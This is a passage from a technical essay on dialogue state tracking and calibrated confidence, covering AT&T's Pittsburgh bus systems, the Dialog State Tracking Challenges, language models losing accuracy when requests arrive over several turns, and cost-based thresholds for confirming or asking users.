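For the 2010 version, Williams deliberately estimated the priors without records of past calls, making each place's prior depend on its number of bus stops. According to his 2011 paper, "downtown" covered 17 stops and had a prior of 0.018, while "airport" covered one and had a prior of 0.00079. But a great many callers wanted the airport, and hardly anyone asked for some neighbourhoods with many stops. With those priors, even if the recogniser scored "airport" at 0.80 and "downtown" at 0.04, downtown would be slightly more probable after the update. The caller could overcome this by repeating the answer, but that would take another turn.

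For the 2011–12 version, Williams took the priors from what callers had asked for in 2010. Re-ranking by the priors had lowered accuracy by 1.7 points for the departure stop and 1.5 for the destination in the earlier version, but now raised it by 1.1 points for each. When Williams reran the tracker with equal priors for all values, accuracy for both kinds of stop was very close to that of the recogniser's top guess, so the priors probably explain most of the change between the two versions.

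The confidence scores caused a different problem. A statistical model first estimated the probabilities that the top guess was right, that a lower guess on the list was right, and that no guess was right. A second step divided the middle probability among the lower guesses, which sometimes unintentionally gave the second guess a higher score than the first. This re-ordering alone lowered the recogniser's accuracy for times by 3.9 points in 2010 and by 3.4 in 2011–12. Williams had found a bug in the 2010 scores, and had trained their model on calls to another system. He retrained the model on calls to the 2010 system for the next version, but the re-ordering still lowered accuracy, so he concluded that the design was at fault because it didn't use the order of the list.

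In 2011–12, some callers said "no" when the system asked them to confirm the day they wanted, because the question's wording confused them, and then asked for the same day again. The hand-written user model failed here because it gave this behaviour a probability of zero. The system's belief in the correct day dropped sharply, and the callers' repeated requests had to make up for that drop.

Correlated errors did the most harm to N-best synthesis. Williams examined all 125 cases in which combining lists had replaced a right answer with a wrong one. In 107 of them (86%), the recogniser had made the same mistake more than once. When callers said "twenty eight X", for instance, a few wrong guesses accounted for most of the confusions. Another caller said "sixty one A" twice, and the second time the recogniser ranked it first. The tracker still assigned the highest belief to "sixty one", which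 had been on both lists, so its answer was wrong.

N-best synthesis would have helped overall if the errors had not been correlated. Better priors or user models wouldn't remove the correlated errors, because the assumption that errors are independent is part of the update rule. Williams suggests training trackers directly to separate right values from wrong ones. Such trackers can learn how errors recur, and his shorter paper on the same systems, *A Critical Analysis Of Two Statistical Spoken Dialog Systems In Public Use*, briefly shows their potential.

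### Where tracking helped

The clearest gain was in identifying the route in 2010, and most of it came from the prior. The recogniser could return any of about 100 Pittsburgh routes, but the system had times for only eight. It opened with "East Pittsburgh bus times", so most callers knew what to ask for, and when the recogniser returned a route outside the eight, it was usually wrong. The prior ranked those eight routes higher, which added 5.4 points of accuracy. In 2011–12, when the system covered about 40 routes, an unlikely route was harder to spot and the prior added only 0.5 points.

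Confidence aggregation was the most dependable mechanism. It raised accuracy in eight of the ten combinations of slot and version, made no difference in one, and lowered it in one. If a caller answers clearly once and then speaks over a passing bus, the system can still use the first answer.

The large gain for the day in 2010 was partly an accident. A bug had made the priors for days almost ten times too small, so the belief seldom passed the threshold for moving on, and the system asked again even when it had the right day. That gave it more lists to combine. The lists for days were also short, and in Williams's 2011 paper the correct day was lower on the list in 46.0% of cases where the top guess was wrong, compared with 27.9% for routes. AT&T fixed the bug for days in the next version but accidentally introduced it for times. Times showed a loss despite the extra questions, because the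 confidence scores had already moved wrong times to the top of the lists and aggregation carried those errors forward.

Williams's earlier simulation of a staff directory had not shown that tracking could do worse than the recogniser's top guess. In Pittsburgh, tracking helped when it added correct information missing from the latest guess, such as what passengers usually ask for or a clear answer from an earlier turn.

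### Assistants without an explicit belief

A language-model assistant normally has no component that performs this update. It generates each reply from the full text of the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. The model may represent uncertainty about the user's goal internally, but it has no table of probabilities that a developer could inspect or correct.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested what happens when a request arrives in pieces (*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2025). They took 600 complete instructions for programming, database queries, calls to software tools, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and split each into short statements. For most of the tasks, a second model played the user and revealed at most one statement per turn. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long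 he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, and the melting may come last. A model that answers before then will say three hours. The correct answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour and Jay gains only 12.

They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction. With all the pieces in one message, the models averaged 95.1% of their score on the original wording, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. With the pieces spread over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39%, even though the scoring rule favoured these longer conversations by counting the best answer a model gave at any point.

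Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) with its bad ones (the 10th). The good runs scored 16% lower than when the model got the full instruction, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero still left a gap of about 30 points, since one different word early on can change the rest of a conversation.

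In the 2026 version of Laban and colleagues' paper, models that answered early scored worse on programming and arithmetic, the two tasks where the timing of first answers varied. Models that first tried a complete answer in the opening fifth of the conversation averaged 30.9 out of 100, while those that waited until the last fifth averaged 64.4. The experiment left the timing to the models, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of problem on which they waited. But later answers also show traces of earlier ones. Correct programs produced over several turns were on average 27% longer than correct programs written from the full instruction, apparently because models built on their earlier attempts.

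A further experiment gives more direct evidence that the earlier answers do harm. At the end of a failed conversation, the simulated user told the model that its answers had been wrong and restated every piece of the request. Laban and colleagues report these scores for GPT-4o on four tasks:

| What GPT-4o received | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
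| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement at the end | 76.6 |

After the restatement, GPT-4o had all the information from the single message, but its context also contained its own wrong answers. It scored 14 points lower than it did with the single message, even though it had more attempts. Warning models in advance that the request would be incomplete and spread over several turns raised scores by only about 1%.

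### What an earlier answer should count for

In the update rule, the system's own action *a* appears only inside the user model. It affects how the system should interpret the user's next words, but isn't itself evidence about what the user wants. If an assistant says "three hours", its own reply shouldn't make it more confident that no snowballs melt; only the user's reaction can do that. An assistant that builds on its own guess as if the user had supplied it resembles the tracker that counted "sixty one" twice. This comparison is an interpretation of the results, since nobody in these experiments measured a belief inside the models.

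A user's reaction to a wrong guess can be hard to interpret. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that when the user adds another detail without objecting, models often take this as approval. The lack of an objection is some evidence that the answer was acceptable, since many people would object to a wrong one, but the simulated users in these tests seldom objected. On this account, part of the loss occurs because users behave differently than the models assume, much as AT&T's user model did not account for callers who said "no" to the right day.

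Liu and colleagues also call early guessing a rational result of training models to be helpful, since that training often penalises evasive replies. They propose having another model rewrite the whole conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. On four of the original tasks, this raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5 to 72.6, compared with 92.7 when the model was given the full instruction. One rewriting rule their method produced was to take details only from the user's turns. Storing facts from the conversation in a separate memory helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini from 53.6 to 56.5, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

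They go further and argue that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, because the user's words don't contain the missing information. That is true early in a conversation, but by the last turn of these tests the user has supplied everything, and models do well when the same pieces arrive together. *Found in Conversation* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt. Training models to handle arithmetic problems that arrived in pieces closed 75% to 100% of the gap, although the smallest model became worse at problems given all at once. Training can apparently teach a model to revise its assumptions, at least when the user eventually provides all the facts.

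An assistant also has to decide how much weight to give an explicit correction. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß studied conversations about solvable and unsolvable maths questions in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* Some models almost completely resisted justified corrections, while others gave way so readily that users could easily manipulate them. In terms of the update rule, the first group acts as if users who object are usually wrong, and the second as if they are always right.

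### Results for newer models

On average, newer models do only slightly better on Laban's test. *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, an article in The Decoder, reports that the average loss fell from 39% to 33% when Laban's team retested with newer models. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Liu and colleagues found a larger loss for GPT-5.2, whose score nearly halved, but they used fewer tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order, so the two results aren't directly comparable. More reasoning before each reply didn't solve the problem either. In Liu's test, DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

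Speech-to-speech assistants show the same pattern. *SCB* (2026) tested four commercial systems, and their accuracy was between 5.0 and 25.3 points lower when the pieces of a request came over several turns than when the same pieces came together in one. The results are more mixed when the split requests are compared with the original wording. A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score on the original wording, 85.0%, but scored only 55.0% when the request was spread over turns. GPT-4o Realtime rose from 70.0% to 76.6%, so choosing a system by its score on the original requests would have meant choosing the wrong one for conversation. A fifth system, LEGO, scored 77.5% in all three conditions, which shows that the loss isn't inevitable.

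The inconsistency also persists, though it is smaller in some tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten models on questions they answered using retrieved documents. When the question came in pieces, the gap between good and bad runs widened for all ten models, by 5.1 to 7.8 points. The best runs stayed about as good as before.

Other recent tests follow conversations in which each turn brings a new question. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), where agents use software tools, Opus 4.8 fell from 74.7% on the opening request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. These figures are weaker evidence about early commitment, because follow-up questions may be harder. *ToolTurns* also notes that its automatic judge was not given the tool results from earlier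 requests, so it could not always identify the source of an agent's information. The fairest tests give the same request both whole and in pieces, but they mostly cover models that developers have since replaced.

If an assistant lists several readings of a request, a developer could turn the list into an explicit belief by having the model score each reading after each turn. Suppose the user writes "optimize the code", and the model scores "make it faster" at 0.5 and "use less memory" at 0.3. As in the 61A example, if the developer asks for the scores again and multiplies them into the belief, the probability of "make it faster" will rise although the user has said nothing new. The assistant should therefore update its belief only when it receives new evidence, such as another message from the user or a file that shows what the program is for.

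## Getting probabilities that can be trusted

If a system gives Boston a probability of 0.9, its designer needs to know how often answers with that score are right. The update rule alone doesn't show this, because wrong priors, poor confidence scores and repeated recognition errors all distort its results. In 2013 researchers began comparing trackers in public competitions that scored the probabilities as well as the answers. Most later work on written dialogues scored only the answers, and many trackers became fully confident even when wrong. Language models have a similar problem with unclear requests.

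### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Suppose three trackers handle the same 100 requests, and each gets 80 of them right.

| | Tracker A | Tracker B | Tracker C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores | 0.80 for all 100 | 0.98 for 50, 0.62 for 50 | 0.99 for 50, 0.95 for 50 |
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 49 of 50, 31 of 50 | 49 of 50, 31 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
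| Area under the ROC curve | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Squared error | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.182 |

Suppose the system acts without asking whenever the score is above 0.9. With tracker B, it acts on 50 requests and makes one mistake. With tracker A, it never acts, and if the threshold were lowered below 0.8, it would act on all 100 requests and make 20 mistakes. Tracker A is perfectly calibrated, since its scores match how often it is right. But it has no discrimination, because its scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

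Tracker C ranks its answers exactly as B does, but its scores are too high, so every answer passes a threshold of 0.9. A threshold of 0.97 would work as well as B's, but the designer could find it only by comparing the scores with records of what users wanted.

To calculate calibration error, the tester groups answers with similar scores, finds the gap between each group's average score and its share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. An ROC curve shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that would pass at each possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Squared error is the average of (1 − score)² for right answers and score² for wrong ones, and it gets worse if either calibration or discrimination is poor.

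### Generative and discriminative trackers

The trackers in the previous section are generative. They model how a goal leads to words and how the recogniser distorts those words, then infer the goal from the recogniser's output. This requires an assumption at every step, such as that recognition errors are independent. Discriminative trackers use a function that maps everything the system observed directly to a probability for each goal, without modelling these steps. Developers fit the function to past dialogues, labelled with what the user wanted at each turn.

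Henderson, Thomson and Young, in *Deep Neural Network Approach for the Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, describe one that uses a neural network. For each value *v* that has appeared on an N-best list, the network computes a number *E*(*v*). Its inputs include the score and rank of *v* on recent lists, and whether the user seemed to say "no" when the system tried to confirm it. The probabilities are

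*P*(*v*) = e^*E*(*v*) / *Z* and *P*(other) = e^*B* / *Z*

Here "other" means that the right value has not appeared yet, *B* is a number the network learns, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The inputs describe how a value has come up in the conversation, so the network can score a bus stop that never appeared in its training data. If repeated guesses in the training dialogues were often repeated mistakes, the network can also learn to give repetition little weight instead of treating it as new evidence.

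Inputs about the conversation made the network much more accurate. It was right 55.0% of the time with only the language-understanding scores and 69.2% of the time with all 12 kinds of input. A baseline that took the highest-scoring guess so far was right 58.4% of the time. Henderson and colleagues also tried five networks with one or more hidden layers. All five had lower squared error than a version with no hidden layers, but only one was more accurate. The extra layers mostly improved the probabilities, and measuring accuracy alone would not have shown this.

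### The Dialog State Tracking Challenges

Henderson, Thomson and Young built their network for the first Dialog State Tracking Challenge. Before these challenges, research groups tested trackers on different services with different measures, so their results were hard to compare. According to *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* (Williams, Henderson and colleagues, 2014), teams received labelled dialogues and, several months later, an unlabelled set. They had a week to run their trackers on it and return the probabilities.

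| Round | Dialogues | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | About 15,000 calls by Pittsburgh bus passengers, used for all stages | Comparison on shared data; callers' goals almost never changed |
| Second | Paid callers looking for restaurants | The goal changed in about 40% of dialogues |
| Third | Paid callers looking for restaurants, pubs or coffee shops | Kinds of venue and slots that were missing from the training data |

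The organisers calculated more than 1,000 figures for each entry. After the first round, they checked which figures rose and fell together and chose three that were largely unrelated: accuracy, squared error and a measure of discrimination from the ROC curve. The squared error is summed over the whole distribution and ranges from 0 to 2. If a tracker gives Chinese food a probability of 0.6 and Indian food 0.4, and the user wants Chinese, the error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

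In the second challenge, the best trackers were right about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a carefully tuned set of hand-written rules. Because of speech recognition errors, no tracker that used only the language-understanding output provided could be right more than 85% of the time, so the best trackers achieved almost half of the possible improvement over the rules. Discriminative methods performed best and soon became standard.

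The three measures didn't always favour the same tracker. *The Third Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, by Henderson, Thomson and Williams, gives results for the user's whole goal. One team's tracker was right on 63.0% of turns, with a squared error of 0.627. At a false-acceptance rate of 5%, it could accept 7.2% of its correct answers. Another team's best tracker was right on 61.0% of turns, but its squared error was lower, at 0.556, and it could accept 25.8% of its correct answers at the same false-acceptance rate. A system that always acts on the top answer would do better with the first tracker, while one that can check doubtful answers with the user would probably do better with the second.

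### How simple rules fared

The organisers of the third challenge included four rule-based trackers as baselines, and only about half of the 28 entries were more accurate than the best of them. That baseline was right on 57.5% of turns, and the winning entry on 64.6%. The baseline came from *A Simple and Generic Belief Tracking Mechanism* (Wang and Lemon, 2013) and needed only a few rules and no training data. *YARBUS* (Fix, 2015) presented another simple set of rules that compared well with the entries in both the second and third challenges.

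One of the baselines, called "focus", updates the probability of each value *v* like this:

*P*ₜ(*v*) = *q*ₜ *P*ₜ₋₁(*v*) + *S*ₜ(*v*)

*S*ₜ(*v*) is the score for *v* in the latest turn, and *q*ₜ is the probability that the latest scores leave unassigned, 1 − Σ *S*ₜ. Henderson and colleagues print *q*ₜ as Σ *S*ₜ, which must be a slip, since a turn in which the system recognised nothing would then erase the whole belief. If Chinese food has a belief of 0.6 and the user now seems to ask for Indian food, with a score of 0.7, Indian food gets 0.7 and Chinese food falls to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The tracker therefore adjusts quickly when the user changes their mind.

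The focus rule also limits the damage from repeated errors. In the 61A example, the recogniser scored the wrong route at 0.50 and the right one at 0.30 every time, and Bayes' rule made the wrong route more likely with each repetition. If the remaining 0.20 is unassigned, the focus rule gives the wrong route 0.60 and the right one 0.36 after two turns. However often the caller repeats the answer, the odds stay at five to three and the wrong route's probability never rises above 0.625.

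But the focus rule wastes evidence when the errors are independent. The earlier caller said "Boston" twice, and the recogniser ranked Austin above it the first time and Houston above it the second. If the top guess scores 0.5 each time and Boston 0.3, the focus rule ends with Houston at 0.50, Boston at 0.36 and Austin at 0.10, whereas Bayes' rule would rank Boston first. Which rule does better depends on how often the recogniser repeats its mistakes, and a discriminative tracker can learn this from data.

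The baselines' scores were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. At a false-acceptance rate of 5%, none of the four could accept any of its correct answers about the user's goal, probably because some wrong answers scored as high as the best right ones. Six of the competing entries had the same problem. A designer who saw only the accuracy figures could easily have chosen a tracker with no safe threshold for accepting its answers.

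### New systems and new domains

A tracker affects the conversations it is used in, because the system asks different questions when the tracker's beliefs differ. The challenge organisers therefore tested trackers on dialogues from a different dialogue manager than the one used for the training dialogues. In the third challenge, callers also changed their minds less often in the test dialogues (16.5%) than in the training dialogues (41.1%), so a tracker that had learned the training rate would have overestimated how often goals changed in the test.

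Relative to the baseline, several teams did better on slots that were new in the test than on slots they had training examples for. Henderson and colleagues suggest that these teams had fitted their models for the familiar slots too closely to the training data and used more general models for the new ones. In the first two challenges, teams often overestimated how much they would beat the baseline by because they had based their estimates on data set aside during development.

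The neural network from the first challenge gives some support to this explanation. It did very well on calls to a system absent from the training data, and less well on two sets of calls that resembled the training data. Its inputs didn't identify the values, so it couldn't learn that the recogniser often confuses two particular routes, but it also couldn't rely on confusions that another recogniser doesn't make. However, the organisers later dropped the test set from the unfamiliar system, and the figures above for the network's inputs and layers come from that set.

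### Written dialogues and the loss of uncertainty

Earlier discriminative trackers often relied on handmade dictionaries of phrases users might choose. The Neural Belief Tracker, which Mrkšić and colleagues published in 2017, replaced these with learned vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. A tracker could then connect "inexpensive" with "cheap" without a dictionary entry. In 2018, researchers released MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations between people about restaurants, hotels, trains and other services. Version 2.2 has 10,419 dialogues.

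The usual measure on MultiWOZ is joint goal accuracy, which counts a turn as right only if every slot is right. A tracker that gets each of five slots right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 59%. *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue* (van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues, 2021) put the best trackers that output a full belief at about 50%. The best that output a single answer reached about 60%, but they gave their wrong answers full confidence.

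Several features of this research encouraged overconfidence. Typed dialogues have no N-best lists or recognition scores, so the input lacks the uncertainty that belief tracking was built to handle. Joint goal accuracy scores a right answer the same whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.99. Training usually rewards a network for putting as much probability as possible on the labelled answer, and a large network can learn to put nearly all of it there. Many of the most accurate trackers copied values from the conversation and produced no distribution over the alternatives.

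Errors in the labels made the remaining probabilities harder to judge. Researchers corrected MultiWOZ's labels for version 2.1 and revised them again for 2.2. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, and a tracker's answers with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. Only about 86% of those answers will match the labels, so the tracker will look overconfident. If a developer lowers the scores to fit the labels, the scores will be too low.

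### What happened when the uncertainty was restored

To get better probabilities, van Niekerk and colleagues trained ten copies of a tracker on different random subsets of the data and averaged their predictions. The single tracker had an accuracy of 51.1% and a calibration error of 15.1%, compared with 52.0% and 6.8% for the ten together. The ten took 768 milliseconds per turn, compared with 78 for one tracker, so the researchers also trained single networks to imitate the group. These had calibration errors of 7.1% and 7.5%.

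A group of trackers can also help to show where uncertainty comes from. If *H* is the entropy of a distribution, then

knowledge uncertainty = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

Suppose two trackers both give Chinese and Indian food a probability of 0.5 each. The average prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does each tracker's prediction, so the difference is zero. Both predictions indicate that the user's words leave the choice open. Now suppose one tracker gives Chinese a probability of 1 and the other gives Indian a probability of 1. The average prediction is unchanged, but each tracker's prediction has an entropy of zero, so the difference is one bit. Such disagreement suggests that the input is unlike the training data. The system should probably ask the user in the first case, while the trackers may need more training in the second.

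To find out whether any of this helped users, van Niekerk and colleagues trained policies with and without the uncertainty measures and tested them with 380 paid participants. Each of the six systems took part in about 550 dialogues. Afterwards, participants said whether they had received everything they asked for.

| Tracker | Success with top answers only | Success with uncertainty added | Gain in points |
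| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single tracker; confidence added | 48.99% | 67.05% | 18.1 |
| Imitates the group's average; confidence and entropy added | 64.09% | 68.25% | 4.2 |
| Also imitates the group's disagreements; confidence and knowledge uncertainty added | 66.25% | 71.61% | 5.4 |

Both systems in each row used the same tracker, so they had the same joint goal accuracy, but all three gains were statistically significant. Accuracy alone therefore could not predict how well a system would serve its users.

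The 18-point gain is probably too large to expect elsewhere, and around five points is a safer estimate. Without uncertainty measures, the system in the first row succeeded at least 15 points less often than the other two, even though the three trackers' accuracies were within about one point of each other. All three policies lacked those measures, so their absence cannot explain the difference. The participants tested only one trained policy per setting, and the first may have been unusually weak with real people. In simulation, where van Niekerk and colleagues averaged over five policies, adding confidence to the first tracker raised success by 4.6 points, from 78.7% to 83.3%.

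### Asking a language model how sure it is

To estimate a language model's confidence in an answer, a developer can ask the model for a number, use the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens if the provider makes them available, or sample several answers and see how many agree.

Sun, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking*, tested token probabilities and stated confidence on MultiWOZ with GPT-4 and two smaller models. One of their methods multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a slot and its value, so a long name can look doubtful just because it is long. A restaurant name with four tokens at 0.95 each scores only 0.81. They also tried showing the model its own answer and asking how likely it was to be right, which improved the stated confidence scores. The most reliable results came from combining token probabilities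 and stated confidence in an open-weight model.

Sun and colleagues describe these results as better calibration, but they measured the area under a curve that depends on how the scores rank the answers. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave that area unchanged. To teach smaller models to state a confidence, they had a model judge how hard each turn was and gave hard turns a random target between 0.7 and 0.8, regardless of how often answers on hard turns were right. Scores trained this way might rank answers well, but a designer should not read them as probabilities.

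Ambiguous requests make all these estimates worse. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer. Another had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third was missing so much context that nobody could answer it without asking what it meant, and they counted a response as right only if it asked for clarification. They tested 16 confidence methods on five models. In the table, a score of 1 means that discarding the least confident responses first removes all the mistakes before any right answers, and 0 means that the method ranks responses no better than chance.

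| Method | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Entropy over sampled meanings | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

The best of the 16 methods on the last test scored only 0.453. Goloburda and colleagues found that questions with several right answers and ambiguous questions cause opposite failures. If the task is to name any desert animal, the samples may include a camel, a fox and a lizard, and their disagreement wrongly suggests that the model lacks the information to answer. If the question is ambiguous, the samples may all follow the same reading, and their agreement hides the ambiguity. The second failure is more serious for an assistant about to act on a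 request.

Agents that act through software tools are also overconfident. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) asked agents to state their confidence while they shopped in a simulated store, did household tasks in a text simulation or used copies of real websites. With GPT-5.1, stated confidence exceeded the success rate in every test, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but a higher success rate doesn't by itself make stated confidence more accurate.

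Matsnev then asked the agents to rate, at each step, how sure they were of the next action and how much the user's request left open. Matsnev had removed details such as a product's colour from half of the tasks in two tests. An agent had to ask for clarification if its second rating reached 0.5. On average across five models, this identified unclear requests better than a single confidence score did. On household tasks, 94% of GPT-5.1's requests for clarification were justified, and it asked in 48% of the cases where it should have. On shopping tasks, these figures were 27% and 11%. Half of the shopping tasks were unclear, so an agent that asked at random would have been justified more often. Average task success also fell from 28.6% with the simplest confidence prompt to 27.0% with the two ratings, possibly because the additional instructions distracted the agents.

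According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), language models can often recognise that a request is ambiguous when asked to judge it, but they seldom ask a clarifying question otherwise. The paper attributes this to training that rewards accurate answers but not questions. The models' judgements of ambiguity can still be useful to developers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that information about ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty scores, although its method needs training data labelled for ambiguity.

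Models are less reliable at explaining why they are uncertain. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that were difficult because a document was missing, the model lacked the ability, or the question was ambiguous. The models tended to attribute their uncertainty to an ambiguous question even when the cause was their own lack of ability, and weaker models did this more. An assistant that relied on these judgements would ask users to clarify requests that were already clear.

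### Do repeated samples count as independent evidence?

Suppose a developer samples 20 interpretations of "optimize the code" from a model, and in all 20 the user wants a faster program. The samples are drawn separately, but they all depend on the same training and the same three words, so their agreement may reflect the model's tendencies more than the user's wishes.

Suppose a model finds the right reading every time for 80% of requests, and the same wrong reading every time for the other 20%. Any single sample then has an 80% chance of being right, or odds of four to one. A developer who treats 20 matching samples as independent evidence would multiply the odds by four for each sample and get about a trillion to one in favour of the shared reading. The true odds are still four to one, because the 19 samples after the first added no information.

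Real models vary more than this, and disagreement between samples can be a useful warning, but the size of the effect is unclear. Goloburda and colleagues measured how well agreement ranks answers. A direct measure of dependence would instead compare how often several samples share a wrong reading with how often independent errors would coincide. Until a developer makes that comparison, it is safer to treat the share of agreeing samples as a single score and use records to learn what it means.

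Different models probably give evidence that is more independent, though not fully so. The ten trackers in the 2021 study were trained on different subsets of the data, and averaging them improved calibration. But they shared a design and a set of labels, so a mistake in the labels could cause errors in all ten. Language models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, so they may interpret "optimize" in the same usual sense.

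### A check to run before setting a threshold

A developer can test any of these scores, whatever method produced them:

1. Collect several hundred real requests that nobody used to train the system or adjust its prompt, and keep unclear requests in their natural proportion. Find out what each user wanted by asking them, or from the result they eventually accepted. A labeller who sees only the words of an unclear request has to guess.
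2. For each request, record the system's preferred interpretation and its score at the moment when it would have to decide whether to act.
3. Sort the requests by score and divide them into about five equal groups. In each group, compare the average score with the share of right interpretations.
4. Use half of the requests to choose a possible threshold. In the other half, count how many requests pass it and how many of those the system misread.
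5. Repeat the fourth step with a score that has nothing to do with confidence, such as the length of the request or the number of steps the agent has taken.

Comparing a score with simple baselines can show that it only seems informative. Matsnev multiplied the confidence values from all the steps of each household task, and for one type of agent the resulting score had an area under the ROC curve of 0.909. Replacing the confidence values with random numbers gave 0.916, and a score based only on the number of steps gave 0.957. Long attempts usually failed, so the agent's stated confidence added nothing to the information in the number of steps.

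Showing that the error rate is low requires checking many requests that pass the threshold. If *n* requests pass and the system misread none of them, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 requests and no mistakes, the rate could still be 5%. To establish that it is below 1%, the system would need to handle about 300 requests without a mistake.

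A developer should run the check again after changing the model, because the same number can mean different things in different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold for asking from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp got better at identifying unclear requests and caught 98% of them, while the share that GPT-5.1 caught fell from 48% to 4%.

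## Deciding whether to act, confirm or ask

Even when its probabilities are well calibrated, the system has to decide what to do. If it is 90% sure that a caller wants the 61C, it can go ahead, check with the caller, or ask for the route again.

Williams describes how AT&T's bus systems in Pittsburgh used two thresholds to choose between these options. When the belief in the top route was high, the system used an implicit confirmation: "Ok, route 61C. To change, say go back. Where are you leaving from?" When the belief was medium, it used an explicit confirmation: "I heard 61C. Is that right?" When the belief was low, it apologised and asked for the route again.

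AT&T set both thresholds by hand, used the same values for every slot and never tuned them. Williams says this was because the systems ran too briefly to learn from transcripts of their calls, and because a belief is supposed to be a true probability, so its thresholds shouldn't need tuning. But the right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, even if a belief of 0.9 means the same for a route as for a destination. Once the system had accepted a route, the recogniser's vocabulary for stops covered only places along it. Accepting the wrong route could therefore make the caller's next answer impossible to recognise, so the route probably deserved a higher threshold.

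### Working out the threshold from costs

Suppose the system's preferred interpretation is right with probability *p*. Success is worth *R*, acting on a wrong interpretation carries a penalty of *C*, a check carries a penalty of *c*, and getting the right answer after a misunderstanding carries a further penalty of *d*. Assume for now that users answer checks correctly and that the system understands their answers.

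| | Interpretation is right | Interpretation is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act now | *R* | −*C* |
| Check first | *R* − *c* | *R* − *c* − *d* |
| Ask again from scratch | *R* − *d* | *R* − *d* |

Acting now is worth *pR* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and checking first is worth *R* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*d*. Subtracting one from the other gives the value of the check:

(1 − *p*)(*R* + *C* − *d*) − *c*

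The system should check when this is positive, which happens when

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*R* + *C* − *d*)

Let *R* be 20, *c* 1 and *d* 2. If the penalty for a wrong act is 10, the system should check whenever *p* is below 0.964. If the penalty is 200, perhaps because the act sends money to a stranger, the threshold rises to 0.995, so the system may act without checking only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.5%.

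Such a high threshold is hard to justify with data. By the 3/*n* rule from the previous section, a developer would need about 650 requests above the threshold without a mistake to show that the error rate is low enough. For most actions where a mistake would be serious, it is simpler to check with the user every time.

The same table gives the lower threshold. Checking is better than asking again when *p* is above *c*/*d*, which is 0.5 here. This threshold doesn't depend on *C*, because neither option risks a wrong act. With *C* at 10, the system should therefore ask again when *p* is below 0.5, check when it is between 0.5 and 0.964, and act when it is higher.

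Now suppose the system can undo a wrong act and redo it for a total penalty of 4. The mistake then leaves the user with *R* − 4, and a check saves only 2 when the interpretation is wrong. Checking beats acting only when *p* is below 0.5, where asking again is better still. The middle band therefore disappears, and the system never needs an explicit confirmation. Making an action easy to reverse can reduce the number of questions as much as a large improvement in recognition would.

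This calculation should use the probability that everything the action depends on is correct. If a system booking a ticket gives the origin, destination and date a probability of 0.97 each, all three pass a threshold of 0.964. But if their errors are independent, the probability that all three are correct is only about 0.91, so the system should check the ticket before buying it.

### Estimating the costs from dialogues

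The costs are hard to determine. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) measured them in syllables, counting everything the user and the system said. He used 2,007 utterances from 16 people who talked to Higgins, a system that guides pedestrians through a simulated city and has to work out where they are from what they can see. The total number of syllables was the best predictor of user satisfaction in these dialogues, explaining about 62% of the variation.

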